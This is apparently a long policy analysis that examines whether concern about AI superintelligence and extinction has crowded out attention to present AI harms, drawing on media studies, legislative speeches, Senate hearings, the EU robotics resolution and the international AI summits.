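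The percentages are hard to compare, because people who list AI risks try to include all of them, while a news article usually covers one or two. The ranking is more informative, but it reveals little about superintelligence, because the category for system failures includes both machines that might wipe out humanity and chatbots that get things wrong. That category appeared in 20 per cent of the American articles. Within it, right-leaning American outlets wrote more about extinction and left-leaning ones wrote more about weak safeguards.

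A high count for a present harm can also mislead. Discrimination and toxic content appeared in 36 per cent of articles in right-leaning American outlets and 25 per cent in left-leaning ones. The right-leaning articles included complaints that Google's Gemini had drawn the founding fathers as people of colour and that chatbots were biased against conservatives. The left-leaning ones included reports of mortgage software that rejected applicants of colour and of the arrest of a woman eight months pregnant after a false facial recognition match. People in AI ethics mostly mean the second kind of story when they say discrimination gets too little attention. A count that combines the two could rise even if stories about wrongful arrests disappeared.

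Because the two studies share a team, a news database and a period, the second doesn't independently confirm the first.

### Warnings after ChatGPT

*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) compared news coverage in the six months before ChatGPT's launch on 30 November 2022 with coverage in the six months after. It used 5,846 articles from 18 of the most visited free news sites in English, including the BBC, Fox News and The Times of India. The average number of articles rose from 132 a month before the launch to 842 a month after it.

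They then used software that labels the kind of situation a sentence describes, such as somebody warning somebody else. Among sentences about AI, the share containing a warning tripled. The share of articles with any language about danger rose from 37.7 to 44.8 per cent. Because there were also six times as many articles, the number containing such language grew more than sevenfold.

Two people each read 400 sentences containing language of this kind, half from before the launch and half from after, to identify the source of the danger. The first reader judged that it was AI in 35 per cent of the earlier sentences and 64 per cent of the later ones, and the second reader's figures were similar. The share of sentences about broad or unspecified threats roughly doubled, from 13 to 28 per cent for the first reader and from 16 to 30.5 per cent for the second. The remaining sentences about danger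 from AI concerned specific harms, such as email fraud and cheating in exams, and their share also rose, from about 22 to 36 per cent for the first reader and from about 15 to 37 per cent for the second.

So vague alarm and reports of particular harms grew together, which counts against the strict zero-sum assumption, at least while total coverage was expanding so fast. It is weaker evidence about extinction in particular. A broad threat need not be an existential one, and ChatGPT gave journalists new harms to report and also made people more worried about the future. The data also end on 31 May 2023, so they cover the pause letter but almost none of the reaction to the one-sentence statement on extinction, which was published on 30 May.

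### The surge of September 2026

Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 drew much more attention. According to *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk* (Hopkins, 2026), his post on X had 104 million views by the next day, and The Wall Street Journal reported it within hours. The view count comes from a commentator's newsletter, and X counts a view each time a post appears on a screen, so the number who read it will be much lower. Still, other media picked up the story. In India, Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon* (2026) introduced readers to a researcher whom hardly anyone had heard of a few days earlier, and the American radio programme On the Media devoted an episode to *How Extinction Entered the AI Debate* (2026).

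Researchers had resigned with similar warnings before, and few people outside the field had noticed. Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, thinks the public paid attention this time because the Hugging Face break-in and OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow had made outsiders take AI more seriously. Fear then spread, he thinks, because it is the simplest story to tell. He also observes that the views that reached the public were among the most extreme, giving mass extinction a moderate probability. If so, more cautious concerns about AI safety may have lost attention along with present harms.

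Lambert's explanation makes it harder to use the resignation as a test. If the July break-in had already changed what editors were looking for, August 2026 is not a clean baseline, and a comparison should start earlier in the year.

Sinha's remark that safety concerns had "completely hijacked" the conversation is an impression and isn't based on a count of articles. Not all of the month's talk about superintelligence was fearful. In the speech to the United Nations that Sinha criticises, President Trump made the race argument, saying that whoever wins "super intelligence" wins. Linehan (2026), in *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?*, complained instead that media coverage of the debate was leaving people "uncomfortably short on answers". That could be true even if the coverage took no space from other topics.

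No known count shows whether coverage of present harms fell that month, but some individual articles added to it. Lennard, for example, published her article about data centres and AI weapons six days after the resignation, as a direct response to the talk of apocalypse. In a quieter month, though, such articles might have been reports about a particular data centre. In polls from late September, large majorities wanted the government both to keep AI under human control and to protect workers. Those polls show what people cared about, but not what they had been reading.

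A researcher could produce the missing count from the news databases that Allaham and colleagues used, by counting weekly articles on subjects such as automated benefit decisions and workplace surveillance from the spring of 2026 to the end of the year. It would help to separate articles that investigate a harm from those that mention it only to say it deserves more attention than extinction.

### Jobs and automation in 33 parliaments

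Legislators have talked about AI mainly in connection with other subjects, and discussion of AI and work has grown quickly. For *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026), Chueri and Törnberg collected 1,514,950 speeches given in 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. They found 19,411 that used words connected with AI, algorithms and automation, then used a Google language model to identify the 5,317 that linked the technology to work. The model's classifications matched a human reader's in 97.8 per cent of a test sample.

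| | 2023 | January to April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Speeches that mention AI or automation, as a share of all speeches | 1.06% | 1.70% |
| Share of those that concern work | 18.0% | 33.8% |
| Speeches on AI and work, as a share of all speeches | 0.19% | 0.57% |

The last row is the product of the first two. Speeches on AI and work tripled as a share of everything said in these parliaments over the three years that began with the pause letter and the statement on extinction. Other speeches about AI grew by only about 30 per cent. Speeches on extinction would mostly fall in this second group, along with those on deepfakes, defence and other topics. So talk of jobs grew while parliaments discussed AI's other problems, though it might have grown even faster without the letter and the statement.

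When legislators described AI as a threat to work, 53.1 per cent of what they said was about people losing their jobs or income. Control of workers by software made up 19.5 per cent, falling behind in the AI economy 14.8 per cent, and skills gaps 12.5 per cent. These figures come from an exploratory step in which a program grouped short summaries of the speeches by similarity and people then named the groups. They cover only speeches already classified as being about work, so they can't show how job loss compares with extinction as a topic in parliament as a whole.

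Job loss also fits awkwardly on the list of present harms. Some has already happened, as in the American regions that installed industrial robots in the 1990s, but politicians often mean losses they expect. In October 2025 Senator Bernie Sanders released a report warning that AI and automation could eliminate nearly 100 million American jobs within ten years. That is a forecast about much more capable machines, and the more jobs such a forecast includes, the closer it comes to a superintelligence argument. People who fear that machines will do everything better than humans might well raise that fear in parliament as a question about unemployment.

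When legislators discussed AI and work, 55.2 per cent of the responses they proposed involved investing in AI or helping firms and public services to adopt it. Regulation or restriction made up 21.8 per cent and training 20.6 per cent. Only 2.3 per cent involved compensating people who lost out, and these speeches mostly restated familiar ideas such as income support and shorter working hours. Conservative, liberal, Christian democratic and radical right parties presented AI as an opportunity in at least 80 per cent of the speeches that took a clear view, while the radical left presented it as a threat in about 90 per cent. The radical right's speeches resembled those of the mainstream right, although Chueri and Törnberg had some reason to expect it to defend threatened workers, because people whose jobs are exposed to automation are more likely to vote for it. Parties in government were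 somewhat keener on adoption than parties in opposition.

These results suggest that the problems of warehouse workers managed by algorithms compete for attention with issues unrelated to extinction. One is national competitiveness, the largest theme when legislators described AI as an opportunity. Another is copyright, which also involves present harms. Protection for artists, writers and the media accounted for 36.1 per cent of the talk about regulation, compared with 13.0 per cent for the management of workers by software, including human oversight of it. Artists may get more attention because they are better organised than warehouse workers.

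Speeches in the main chamber are only part of a legislature's work, and much of a law's detail comes from committees. Speeches are also a poor guide to which laws pass. Chueri and Törnberg finished collecting speeches before the summer of 2026, so their study can't show whether the break-in or Coxon's resignation changed what legislators talk about.

### Reports by American state committees

Many American states have set up committees to study AI before legislating on it. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) covers all 18 that had published a report, and compares the risks in those reports with the risks in 65 research documents from the MIT repository. All but one of the reports date from 2023 or later, when committee members had almost certainly heard the warnings about extinction.

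| Risk | Research documents | State reports |
|---|---|---|
| AI pursuing its own goals against human ones | 48% | 0% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons or mass harm | 57% | 16% |
| Loss of human agency | 33% | 5% |
| Concentration of power | 41% | 16% |
| Environmental harm | 38% | 16% |
| Unfair discrimination | 63% | 61% |
| Greater inequality and worse jobs | 41% | 44% |
| AI that works worse for some groups | 17% | 50% |

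The study gives the share of reports on cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm as 13 per cent in its text and 16 per cent in its table. Three of the 18 reports would be just under 17 per cent and two would be 11 per cent, so the table is more likely to be right. With only 18 reports, counting one more or one fewer in a category changes its share by more than five percentage points.

No committee mentioned the central fear of the superintelligence argument, and discrimination appeared in the reports about as often as in the research, so concern about extinction probably hadn't crowded discrimination out of these documents. The comparison makes the committees look less worried about catastrophe than they were, because the repository draws on documents that set out to classify AI risks, while a committee asked to advise on chatbots in state offices had no reason to cover every risk. States also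 have little to do with weapons policy.

The reports did neglect some present harms. Few discussed the energy and water that AI uses or the power of the companies that sell it. Superintelligence can't have displaced these topics, because no report mentioned it. Discussion of AI's benefits is more likely to have done so. Migineishvili and colleagues scored how thoroughly each report discussed the benefits and risks of AI in nine areas, such as health and transport. Benefits scored higher overall. For government services, benefits scored 83 per cent of the maximum and risks 58 per cent. For agriculture, no report mentioned a risk.

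The committees also wrote as if the spread of AI were certain. New Jersey's report argued that the state should not wait until people understood the technology better, because "the learning curve is too steep to allow delay". Of the 35 outside participants who informed the report, 19 came from industry and three from civic groups. Hardly any report considered whether the state might be better off without a particular system. That omission matters when a system wrongly denies someone benefits, because the best remedy might be to stop using it.

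### Six hearings in the United States Senate

Superintelligence was far more prominent in Washington. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) analyses six hearings on AI that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. The witnesses included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, who had both signed the pause letter. Two of the hearings were about present harms, one on journalism and one on deepfakes in elections.

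Leach writes that industry representatives made up ten of 16 participants, but her own list has 21 names. Eight belonged only to the technology industry, and 13 had a present or past connection with it. The 13 include William Saunders, who had left OpenAI, and Margaret Mitchell, who had worked on AI ethics at Google, and neither represented a company. Industry was still the largest group. The list includes three representatives of media companies but no trade union or civil rights organisation.

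Leach reads the testimony for assumptions that witnesses and senators shared, and finds three.

The first claim is that AI will bring enormous benefits. Altman told senators that OpenAI hoped to build tools that would help with climate change and cancer, but that its existing systems could not do this. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, later listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses", without Altman's qualification. Russell estimated the value of human-level AI at 14 quadrillion dollars or more, over 200 times the value of the American stock market. Leach argues that benefits on this scale make any present harm seem acceptable.

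The second claim is that nobody can stop AI. William Dally of the chip maker NVIDIA and Senator Cory Booker both said that the genie was out of the bottle. Blumenthal thought that superhuman AI might be only a couple of years away, but said of a pause, "I don't think it's going to happen."

The third, which Leach calls AI nationalism, is that American companies are defending American values. Rijul Gupta, who runs a deepfake-detection company, warned senators against China's state-driven approach to regulation and contrasted it with America's market-driven one. Christina Montgomery of IBM asked for "precision regulation", meaning rules for particular uses of AI rather than for the technology itself.

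Together these assumptions made it look unreasonable to pause AI development, limit its speed, curb the power of the largest companies, or have the state direct it strongly. A pause would be futile if AI is inevitable, and strong state direction would resemble China's approach. But this only partly fits the distraction argument. People who fear superintelligence tend to want a pause or a speed limit, so the talk of future AI in these hearings worked against their aims too. Precision regulation could suit people worried about present harms quite well, since it covers particular uses of AI, such as hiring software. The case against broader regulation relied mostly on the promise of AI and the race to develop it, and less on fear of extinction.

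Leach reads closely and picks out representative passages, but doesn't count how often each idea came up or was challenged. Another reader might have chosen different passages. Altman also used the first hearing to propose a federal agency to license the most capable models, which is hard to reconcile with an account in which the industry made all strong regulation seem absurd. The evidence shows that influential senators repeated the industry's assumptions, but not that they would have paid more attention to discrimination or data centres if the witnesses had discussed only existing products.

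### How a few words can frame a debate

The state reports and the hearings can both be accurate pictures of how American legislators talk, because one study counts topics and the other looks at framing. Framing an issue means stressing some of its features, which makes some solutions seem natural and others odd. Stating a frame need not take long. Two per cent of Leach's 15 hours is 18 minutes, which a topic count would record as a minor theme. But that is enough time for every senator on a panel to say that nobody can stop AI, and if they all believe it, the rest of the testimony will be about how to adapt.

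The order and authority of witnesses can also narrow what legislators discuss. If the first witness is a laboratory head who says AI may soon exceed human abilities, senators may spend the next two hours asking which models are powerful enough to regulate. A cheap program that scores benefit claims would not qualify, however much damage it did, even though nobody had argued against covering it.

A few mentions of superintelligence may frame the rest of a debate, so a low count of mentions is weaker evidence than it looks that the topic hasn't displaced near-term issues. But critics could say this about any count, however low. Anyone who makes this claim should be able to name a decision that would have been different without those mentions, such as which witnesses a committee called or which systems a bill covered.

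An experiment could test whether talk of superintelligence distracts legislators from near-term issues. Researchers could randomly assign several hundred legislative staff to read one of three versions of a real hearing transcript: the full text, the text without the passages on catastrophe, or the text without those on future cures and the race with China. Each person would then divide ten days of committee time among a set of bills, including one on hiring software and one on catastrophic risk. Because the days are limited, staff would have to choose between bills, which rating scales in surveys don't require. Comparing the groups would also separate the effect of fear from the effect of promise, which arguments about distraction usually treat as one.

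Researchers could run a rougher test on real debates using the transcripts that Chueri and Törnberg collected. They could compare what legislators propose before and after the first mention of superintelligence in each debate, then make the same comparison over the same stretches of debates in which nobody mentions it. Suppose that proposals on present harms fall from 50 to 35 per cent of the total after a mention, and from 50 to 45 per cent in the other debates. The mention would then account for at most about ten points of the fall, and perhaps less, since a speaker may bring up superintelligence because the debate is already moving away from present harms. If the two falls were the same size, and the staff in the experiment chose the same bills whichever transcript they read, a small share of words about superintelligence would probably mean a small influence.

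## Case study: robot law in Europe and the American reports of 2016

Besides counting how often legislators mention superintelligence in speeches, researchers can trace a single mention through drafts and amendments. In May 2016 a committee of the European Parliament received a draft on robots that included a warning of a threat to the survival of the human species. By February 2017 the members had removed the warning, along with the draft's boldest proposals on jobs.

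### How the warning entered a text about robots

The Parliament's Committee on Legal Affairs set up a working group on robots and AI in January 2015. Mady Delvaux, a socialist from Luxembourg, was the rapporteur, the member responsible for drafting the text and steering it to a vote. The European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2016), her draft, dealt mostly with driverless cars, drones, surgical robots and who pays when a machine hurts somebody. But one recital, a clause that gives reasons and creates no duties, said that AI could surpass human intellectual capacity "within the space of a few decades". It added that unless people prepared for this, they might lose control of their creation and perhaps the ability "to ensure the survival of the species".

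The recital states the superintelligence argument in one sentence, without any of Bostrom's reasons for expecting a machine to resist its makers. The draft names no source for it. The committee had commissioned a study from Nathalie Nevejans, a law lecturer at the University of Artois. Her *European Civil Law Rules in Robotics* (2016) connects the recital with warnings that Bill Gates, Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk gave in 2014 and 2015. The timing makes a link plausible, and a Greek member, Notis Marias, cited Hawking in one of his amendments, but neither fact shows what Delvaux had read.

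The draft also contained the opposite argument, that robots and AI had the potential for "virtually unbounded prosperity" in the longer term.

### What the members changed

The full European Parliament adopted the final text, *Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, on 16 February 2017. Agence Europe's *European Parliament rejects idea of basic universal income* reports a vote of 396 to 123 with 85 abstentions, but the Parliament's online summary gives 451 to 138 with 20 abstentions.

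| Subject | Draft, May 2016 | Resolution, February 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | Possible within a few decades, and a possible threat to human control and survival | Possible "in the long-term", with no mention of danger |
| Asimov's laws | Directed at designers, producers and operators, at least until robots become self-aware | Directed at the same people, with no mention of self-awareness |
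| Electronic persons | A legal status with "specific rights and obligations" | A status "in the long run", with a duty to make good any damage |
| Long-term prosperity | "Virtually unbounded" | Removed |
| Jobs | Governments should seriously consider a basic income, and companies should disclose how much they use robots | The Commission should monitor job trends and study the effects on social security |
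| Liability | Strict liability as the rule | The Commission should choose between strict liability and a risk-management approach |

The European Parliament's record of the committee's amendments shows how the superintelligence recital was shortened. Three liberals, including the future Estonian prime minister Kaja Kallas, proposed deleting it. Axel Voss, a German Christian Democrat, proposed keeping the forecast but removing the warning of danger. Delvaux herself proposed replacing "a few decades" with "a long-term perspective". The final version used Delvaux's timescale and left out the warning, as Voss had proposed.

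Max Andersson, a Swedish Green, proposed a new recital to go directly after the draft's warning about the survival of the species. It said that automated decisions influence the choices of businesses, courts and public authorities, and that people must be able to check them. The resolution included his recital word for word. The warning evidently didn't stop him from raising a present harm.

Committee members proposed five amendments to change or delete the superintelligence recital, and eight to the recital on human dignity and robot care. The committee's amendments are numbered up to at least 351, so the five make up less than 1.5 per cent. The number of amendments is a crude measure of effort, since some can take much longer to write or debate than others, but it gives no sign that superintelligence took up much of the committee's time.

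The draft would have made companies disclose how many "smart robots" they used and what they saved in social security contributions by using them, but the resolution includes neither requirement. The Parliament also rejected the call to consider a basic income, as Basic Income News (2017) reported. According to EU Reporter (2017), Delvaux blamed a right-wing coalition of liberals, Christian Democrats and conservatives, which she said had refused to consider possible harm to the labour market. However, two of the liberals who wanted to delete the superintelligence recital had also proposed a European debate on basic income.

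The parts of the text on superintelligence and on jobs both shrank. If discussion of superintelligence had displaced discussion of jobs, the part on superintelligence should have held steady or grown. A majority that wanted to encourage the robotics industry had reasons to dislike talk of both extinction and robot taxes.

The resolution did gain two demands that people worried about superintelligence would welcome, one for humans to have control over intelligent machines "at all times" and one for research into the possible long-term risks of robotics and AI. The draft had instead called for research with quick checks on its results, to find out the "real risks".

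### Which demands needed superintelligence

In a resolution of this kind, the Parliament asks the European Commission to propose a law under Article 225 of the EU's main treaty. The Commission can decline if it gives reasons. The list of requests was therefore the important part of the resolution, and nearly all of them would have made equal sense without the recital that the three liberals tried to delete.

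The case for new liability rules was based on machines that learn. Under the EU's product liability directive of 1985, an injured person had to prove the damage, a defect in the product and a causal link between them. Suppose a warehouse robot learns from experience that the quickest route crosses a footpath, and hits somebody there. Even if the robot can do little more than find a shortcut, the victim may struggle to show that it was defective when it left the factory, and the owner may say that nobody could have foreseen the new route.

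To address the same problem, the resolution suggested compulsory insurance, as for cars, with a fund to compensate people hurt by uninsured robots. A registration number would let anyone look up the fund behind a particular machine. The resolution also warned that replacing human carers with robots could "dehumanise" care, and even a fairly unintelligent machine can do that if it leaves a patient alone all day. The passages on jobs did rely on forecasts, but the forecasts were that robots would take over some work, which industrial robots had been doing for decades.

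Isaac Asimov's laws were fictional rules for robots, the first of which forbids them to injure people. The resolution applied the laws to designers, producers and operators because nobody can convert them into machine code. Nevejans objected that Asimov had made the laws vague on purpose, to produce better plots, and had never meant them for humans. None of the resolution's practical demands depended on the laws. Its rules for engineers came from a separate charter, which called for privacy, traceable decisions and "kill switches", among other things.

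Electronic personality came closest to depending on an assumption about future machines, because the resolution reserved it for "the most sophisticated autonomous robots". But that assumption concerns autonomy rather than intelligence. A company is a legal person although it has no mind, and a robot could pay for damage from its own fund without being more intelligent than its owner.

### The dispute over electronic personality

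The proposal was the last of six options in one paragraph, and the Parliament asked the Commission only to "explore, analyse and consider" them, but it became the most controversial part of the resolution. In April 2018, 156 experts from 14 European countries warned the Commission against it in an open letter organised by Nevejans (Delcker, 2018, *Europe divided over robot ‘personhood’*). More than 200 people eventually signed the letter.

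The letter's signatories called the idea "ideological and nonsensical and non-pragmatic" (quoted in Euronews, 2018). They thought the proposal overestimated what even the most advanced robots could do. The Irish Times' *Robotics experts tell EU to stop relying on science fiction* reports that they accused the Parliament of "a superficial understanding" of how robots learn and how unpredictable they are. They also denied that it would be impossible to prove who was liable for a robot's actions.

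They rejected each legal model that a robot's status might follow. A status modeled on that of a human being would give the robot rights such as dignity and pay, which would conflict with human rights. The model of a company or a trust would not work either, because each has people who represent or manage it. Nevejans had described the resulting dilemma in 2016. If a person is behind the robot, the new status is an elaborate way of reaching that person, and if nobody is, the law would be treating a machine without a will of its own as a legal actor.

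Critics also suspected manufacturers' motives. Noel Sharkey, a roboticist who signed the letter, called the proposal "a slimy way of manufacturers getting out of their responsibility". This danger was real, but a government could have created it without granting robots electronic personality. Another option in Delvaux's draft would have limited claims for damaged property to the money in the robot's fund. If a robot with a fund of 500,000 euros burned down a warehouse worth 2 million, the owner would have lost 1.5 million. The resolution kept a looser version of that option, which limited liability for anyone who paid into a fund.

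Defenders compared the proposal with company law. Stefania Lucchetti, a corporate lawyer in Milan, told Delcker that the usual practice of holding the manufacturer or owner liable would stop working once machines were fully autonomous. A legal personality "like companies have" would provide somebody to sue, without implying that a robot was conscious or could marry.

Delvaux's own defence was more modest. Hansens's *Mady Delvaux says European Parliament does not want to give robots human rights* reports her saying that the Parliament had only asked for a study and had never wanted to give robots human rights. She preferred to put responsibility on whoever was best placed to prevent the risk, and complained that the experts had read only part of her report. She was right about the wording of the resolution, which also says that, for now, responsibility "must lie with a human and not a robot".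 But the critics had some basis for their reading, because her 2016 draft had referred to robots' "specific rights".

Nevejans took the danger of superintelligence more seriously than the Parliament did. She wrote in her study that conscious machines more intelligent than people could doom humanity, and she wanted strict regulation of any research that might produce them. Yet she thought electronic personality came from science fiction. The two sides did not divide over superintelligence, since someone can fear it and still want ordinary liability law for ordinary robots.

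If anything speculative drew experts' attention away from liability in 2018, it was robot personhood, which is closer to the research on robot rights than to the fear of extinction. One could answer that the idea of personhood and the fear of extinction come from the same films and novels. Stengler and Escudero Pérez write in *SiP 2017 panel* that popular culture seems to strongly influence how legislators approach robots. For *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, Chubb, Reed and Cowling (2022) interviewed 25 scholars in 2020 and found a similar belief that the dominant stories about AI, including those about superintelligence, distract the public from what the technology can do. The interviews recorded scholars' opinions but did not test whether the stories had changed anyone's attention or any law.

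### What became law

The Commission responded to the resolution in May 2017. According to National Law Review, it planned to work on product liability and safety, to address certification and insurance for autonomous cars, and to fund research. The Commission's AI strategy of April 2018 did not include electronic personality. In November 2019 an expert group appointed by the Commission advised against the idea, arguing that existing people or organisations could and should answer for any harm. The group added that an electronic person would need its own assets to pay victims, which would in effect cap liability at the value of those assets.

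In October 2020 the Parliament abandoned the idea too, in a new resolution on liability for AI with Axel Voss as rapporteur. The Parliament saw no need to give AI systems legal personality, because nearly every harm they cause can be traced to somebody who built, used or interfered with the system.

The main liability reform came in 2024 with a new Product Liability Directive. It replaces the 1985 rules for products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. The Commission's stated reasons were that the old directive left it unclear whether software counted as a product, and that victims found it too hard to prove defects in complex technology. The new directive:

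- covers software, including AI, whether or not it comes inside a machine;
- tells courts to consider a product's ability to go on learning after its sale when they decide whether it is defective;
- lets courts order a manufacturer to disclose evidence, and presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be right.

The person hit by the warehouse robot would therefore have a better chance in court than in 2017. This deals with much of the problem the Parliament described, although the EU has not adopted electronic personhood, compulsory insurance or a general register of robots.

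The directive does little for victims of biased software, since it covers death, injury, and damage to property or data, but not discrimination alone. A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive of September 2022, would have helped them by making it easier, in fault-based claims, to obtain evidence about high-risk systems and to connect the fault with what the system did. The Commission gave the example of a job applicant whom recruitment software had discriminated against. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and it did so later that year. Voss, who was then steering the proposal through the Parliament, blamed pressure from industry.

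This is the clearest loss for present harms in the whole sequence, and superintelligence appears in neither explanation.

The EU's Machinery Regulation, adopted in June 2023, will apply to factory robots from 20 January 2027. It replaces a 2006 directive that the Commission had concluded did not sufficiently cover risks from newer technology, such as robots that share a workspace with people. If a machine relies on a self-learning component for safety, an independent body will have to assess it before sale. One example is a camera system that has learned to recognise people and stops a robot arm when somebody comes too close. The later AI Act also covers some machinery.

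### The American reports of 2016

In October 2016, while the committee in Brussels was collecting amendments, the Obama administration published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. The report discussed superintelligence, including the possibility of an intelligence explosion and of human extinction, and concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligent AI "should have little impact on current policy".

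According to the report, the government should adopt almost exactly the same policies in the near to medium term whether or not fears about superintelligence are justified. The government should address existing security, privacy and safety risks, which would also be the best preparation for more extreme ones, and fund research on longer-term capabilities. On this reasoning, policymakers can adopt these policies without first agreeing on how probable superintelligence is.

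The argument is valid, but it depends on the right policy being the same whether or not the fears are justified. That was a reasonable assumption in 2016, when the report agreed with private-sector experts that general AI was at least decades away and when hardly anyone in government was considering a halt to development. The assumption is harder to accept for a ban on training the largest models, which would do serious harm if the fears were unjustified and might be essential if they were justified. The report partly allowed for this by recommending that officials watch for milestones in AI and keep senior leaders informed.

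The report dismissed superintelligence as a guide to policy, but it gave considerable attention to present harms. It discussed bias in criminal justice software and recommended that federal agencies take extra care to ensure the fairness of systems that help make important decisions about individuals. It also cited an estimate that automation would put pressure on 83 per cent of jobs paying less than 20 dollars an hour.

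Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) had published its first report a month earlier. Its panel of 17, led by the computer scientist Peter Stone, described how AI might affect a typical North American city by 2030 in eight areas, including transport, health care and employment. The panel found no cause for concern that AI was an imminent threat to humankind. It said that nobody had developed machines with lasting goals and intentions of their own, or was likely to soon. It recommended more technical expertise in government and fewer obstacles to research on fairness, privacy and security. It thought regulating AI in general would be a mistake.

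The AI100 panel also warned that fear could lead to missteps that slowed AI down or drove it underground, hindering work on making it safe. The panel was at least as worried about too much regulation as about too little, whereas critics of superintelligence arguments usually fear that present systems will be regulated too little.

### Europe and America compared

The European Parliament's 2017 resolution on robots mentioned superintelligence in a recital, and the EU later passed a liability law that covers learning machines. The White House set superintelligence aside in its 2016 report, and Congress passed no comparable law. Factors other than the recital could explain this difference. The EU regulates most products more heavily than the United States does, and the Obama administration left office three months after its report. The 1985 liability directive also required the Commission to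 review it every five years, so a reform might have come without the resolution.

The European case refutes the strongest form of the distraction argument, that any official talk of superintelligence pushes present harms out of a text. The resolution contains one sentence on AI surpassing people and dozens of paragraphs on cars, drones, surgery, care and liability. The case is much weaker evidence about whether such talk has small effects. If Delvaux's working group had never discussed the survival of the species, it might have spent that time on something else, such as software that scores benefit claims.

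Talk of superintelligence could also have done harm by making practical proposals look silly. The Luxembourg magazine Delano reported that sources in Brussels considered Delvaux's draft far-fetched and that the Commission did not seem keen to draft a law on robot liability. If officials set aside the sections on insurance because they found the recital on the survival of the species ridiculous, that would be displacement, though not because of limited attention. But the sources are anonymous, they might have been reacting to the proposal for electronic persons, and the Commission announced its work on product liability within three months of the vote. The Commission's internal correspondence from 2016 and early 2017 might give a better answer.

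## Case study: international summits and the EU AI Act

In 2017 the European Parliament removed a warning about human survival from a text on robots. Six years later the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, organised an international summit around much the same worry. Critics have often said that this worry pushes present harms aside. The European Union's AI Act is a better test of that claim, because it covers both risky uses of AI, such as hiring and policing, and the most capable models. In 2026 the EU postponed the rules on risky uses but left the rules on capable models in force.

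### What governments discussed at Bletchley

The UK government deliberately limited the agenda of the summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Its *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023) focused on two risks of "frontier AI", its term for the most capable general-purpose models. These were misuse, such as help with a biological attack, and loss of control. The government accepted that misinformation, discrimination and mass automation also mattered, but thought that national governments and existing international bodies could handle them best. It named the OECD, the Global Partnership on AI, the Council of Europe and the G7's Hiroshima AI Process.

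*UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists nine countries, including China, Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria, that took part at Bletchley but did not belong to the G7, the OECD or the Global Partnership. Gwagwa and Mollema (2024) worry about this kind of exclusion in *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. They think a world in which rich countries and companies write the rules for everyone else is a more realistic worst case than a superintelligence that destroys the world to make paperclips.

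The programme covered present harms more than the plan suggests. *AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) lists four round tables on risk for the first day, covering misuse, unpredictable leaps in capability, loss of control, and the effects of AI on society. The last included elections, bias, crime and global inequality.

In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), 28 countries and the EU called fairness, privacy and the reduction of bias "critically important". They also warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", though they did not mention extinction. But their agenda for future work covered only the risks of frontier AI.

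Without the fear of frontier AI, Sunak would probably have called no summit at all, rather than one on present harms such as discrimination. The summit could still have set back work on present harms if ministers spent time on Bletchley that they would otherwise have spent on domestic rules. But the government had already decided against an early AI law. Its white paper of March 2023 left AI to existing regulators, and it came out within days of the pause letter, so the letter can hardly have shaped it.

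The summit also led to some official work on present harms. Governments agreed to support a scientific report led by Yoshua Bengio. Its first full edition, published in January 2025 as the *International AI Safety Report*, covers bias, jobs, privacy, copyright and environmental damage as well as loss of control. The *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (UK government, 2023) reports that participants noted that work on frontier risks and work on existing harms were "not mutually exclusive", and that many wanted governments to tackle both at once. The UK, as host, had reason to report agreement, but the summary also records that participants disagreed about which risks should come first.

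### The objections to Bletchley

Shortly before the summit, more than 100 organisations and individuals sent Sunak an open letter calling the event a missed opportunity. The Trades Union Congress, the Open Rights Group and Connected by Data, which campaigns for public involvement in decisions about data, coordinated the letter. The signatories objected to the emphasis on remote existential risks when people were already losing jobs because of algorithms or being unfairly profiled for loans. They also objected that the summit included the large technology companies but not the people most affected by AI.

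Computer Weekly's *AI Safety Summit* reports similar criticism from unions and civil society organisations during the event. The complaint about who was invited would have applied to any summit with around 100 places and the same guest list, even one about hiring software. Academics' opinions were more mixed. One academic whose reaction the University of Oxford collected considered hype harmful and did not rank killer robots among the main worries, but still called Bletchley a good start.

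In its February 2024 report *Large language models and generative AI*, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee concluded that apocalyptic fears were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues. It judged that existential risks would almost certainly not occur within three years, and very probably not within ten. It also thought the government had become too focused on a narrow idea of AI safety.

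The peers wanted ministers to do more about copyright and near-term security risks, which supports part of the critics' case. But they also wanted ministers to focus more on commercial opportunities, and warned that Britain could miss an "AI goldrush". A government could follow the advice on commercial opportunities without doing anything more about discrimination.

### Paris and New Delhi

After a smaller summit in Seoul in May 2024, the hosts of the next two summits dropped "safety" from the title. France held an AI Action Summit in February 2025, and India held an AI Impact Summit in February 2026.

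| | Bletchley, 2023 | Paris, 2025 | New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | One of the two main risks | Not singled out, though the statement praises earlier work on safety | Not singled out, though "safe and trusted AI" is one of seven themes |
| Present harms | Bias, privacy and unfairness acknowledged, mostly left to other forums | Jobs, the environment, concentrated markets and unequal access | Skills, unequal access and the demands of AI on energy |
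| Who endorsed the text | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China | About 60 countries and organisations, including China, but not the United States or Britain | More than 80 countries, including the United States, Britain and China |
| Legal force | None | None | None |

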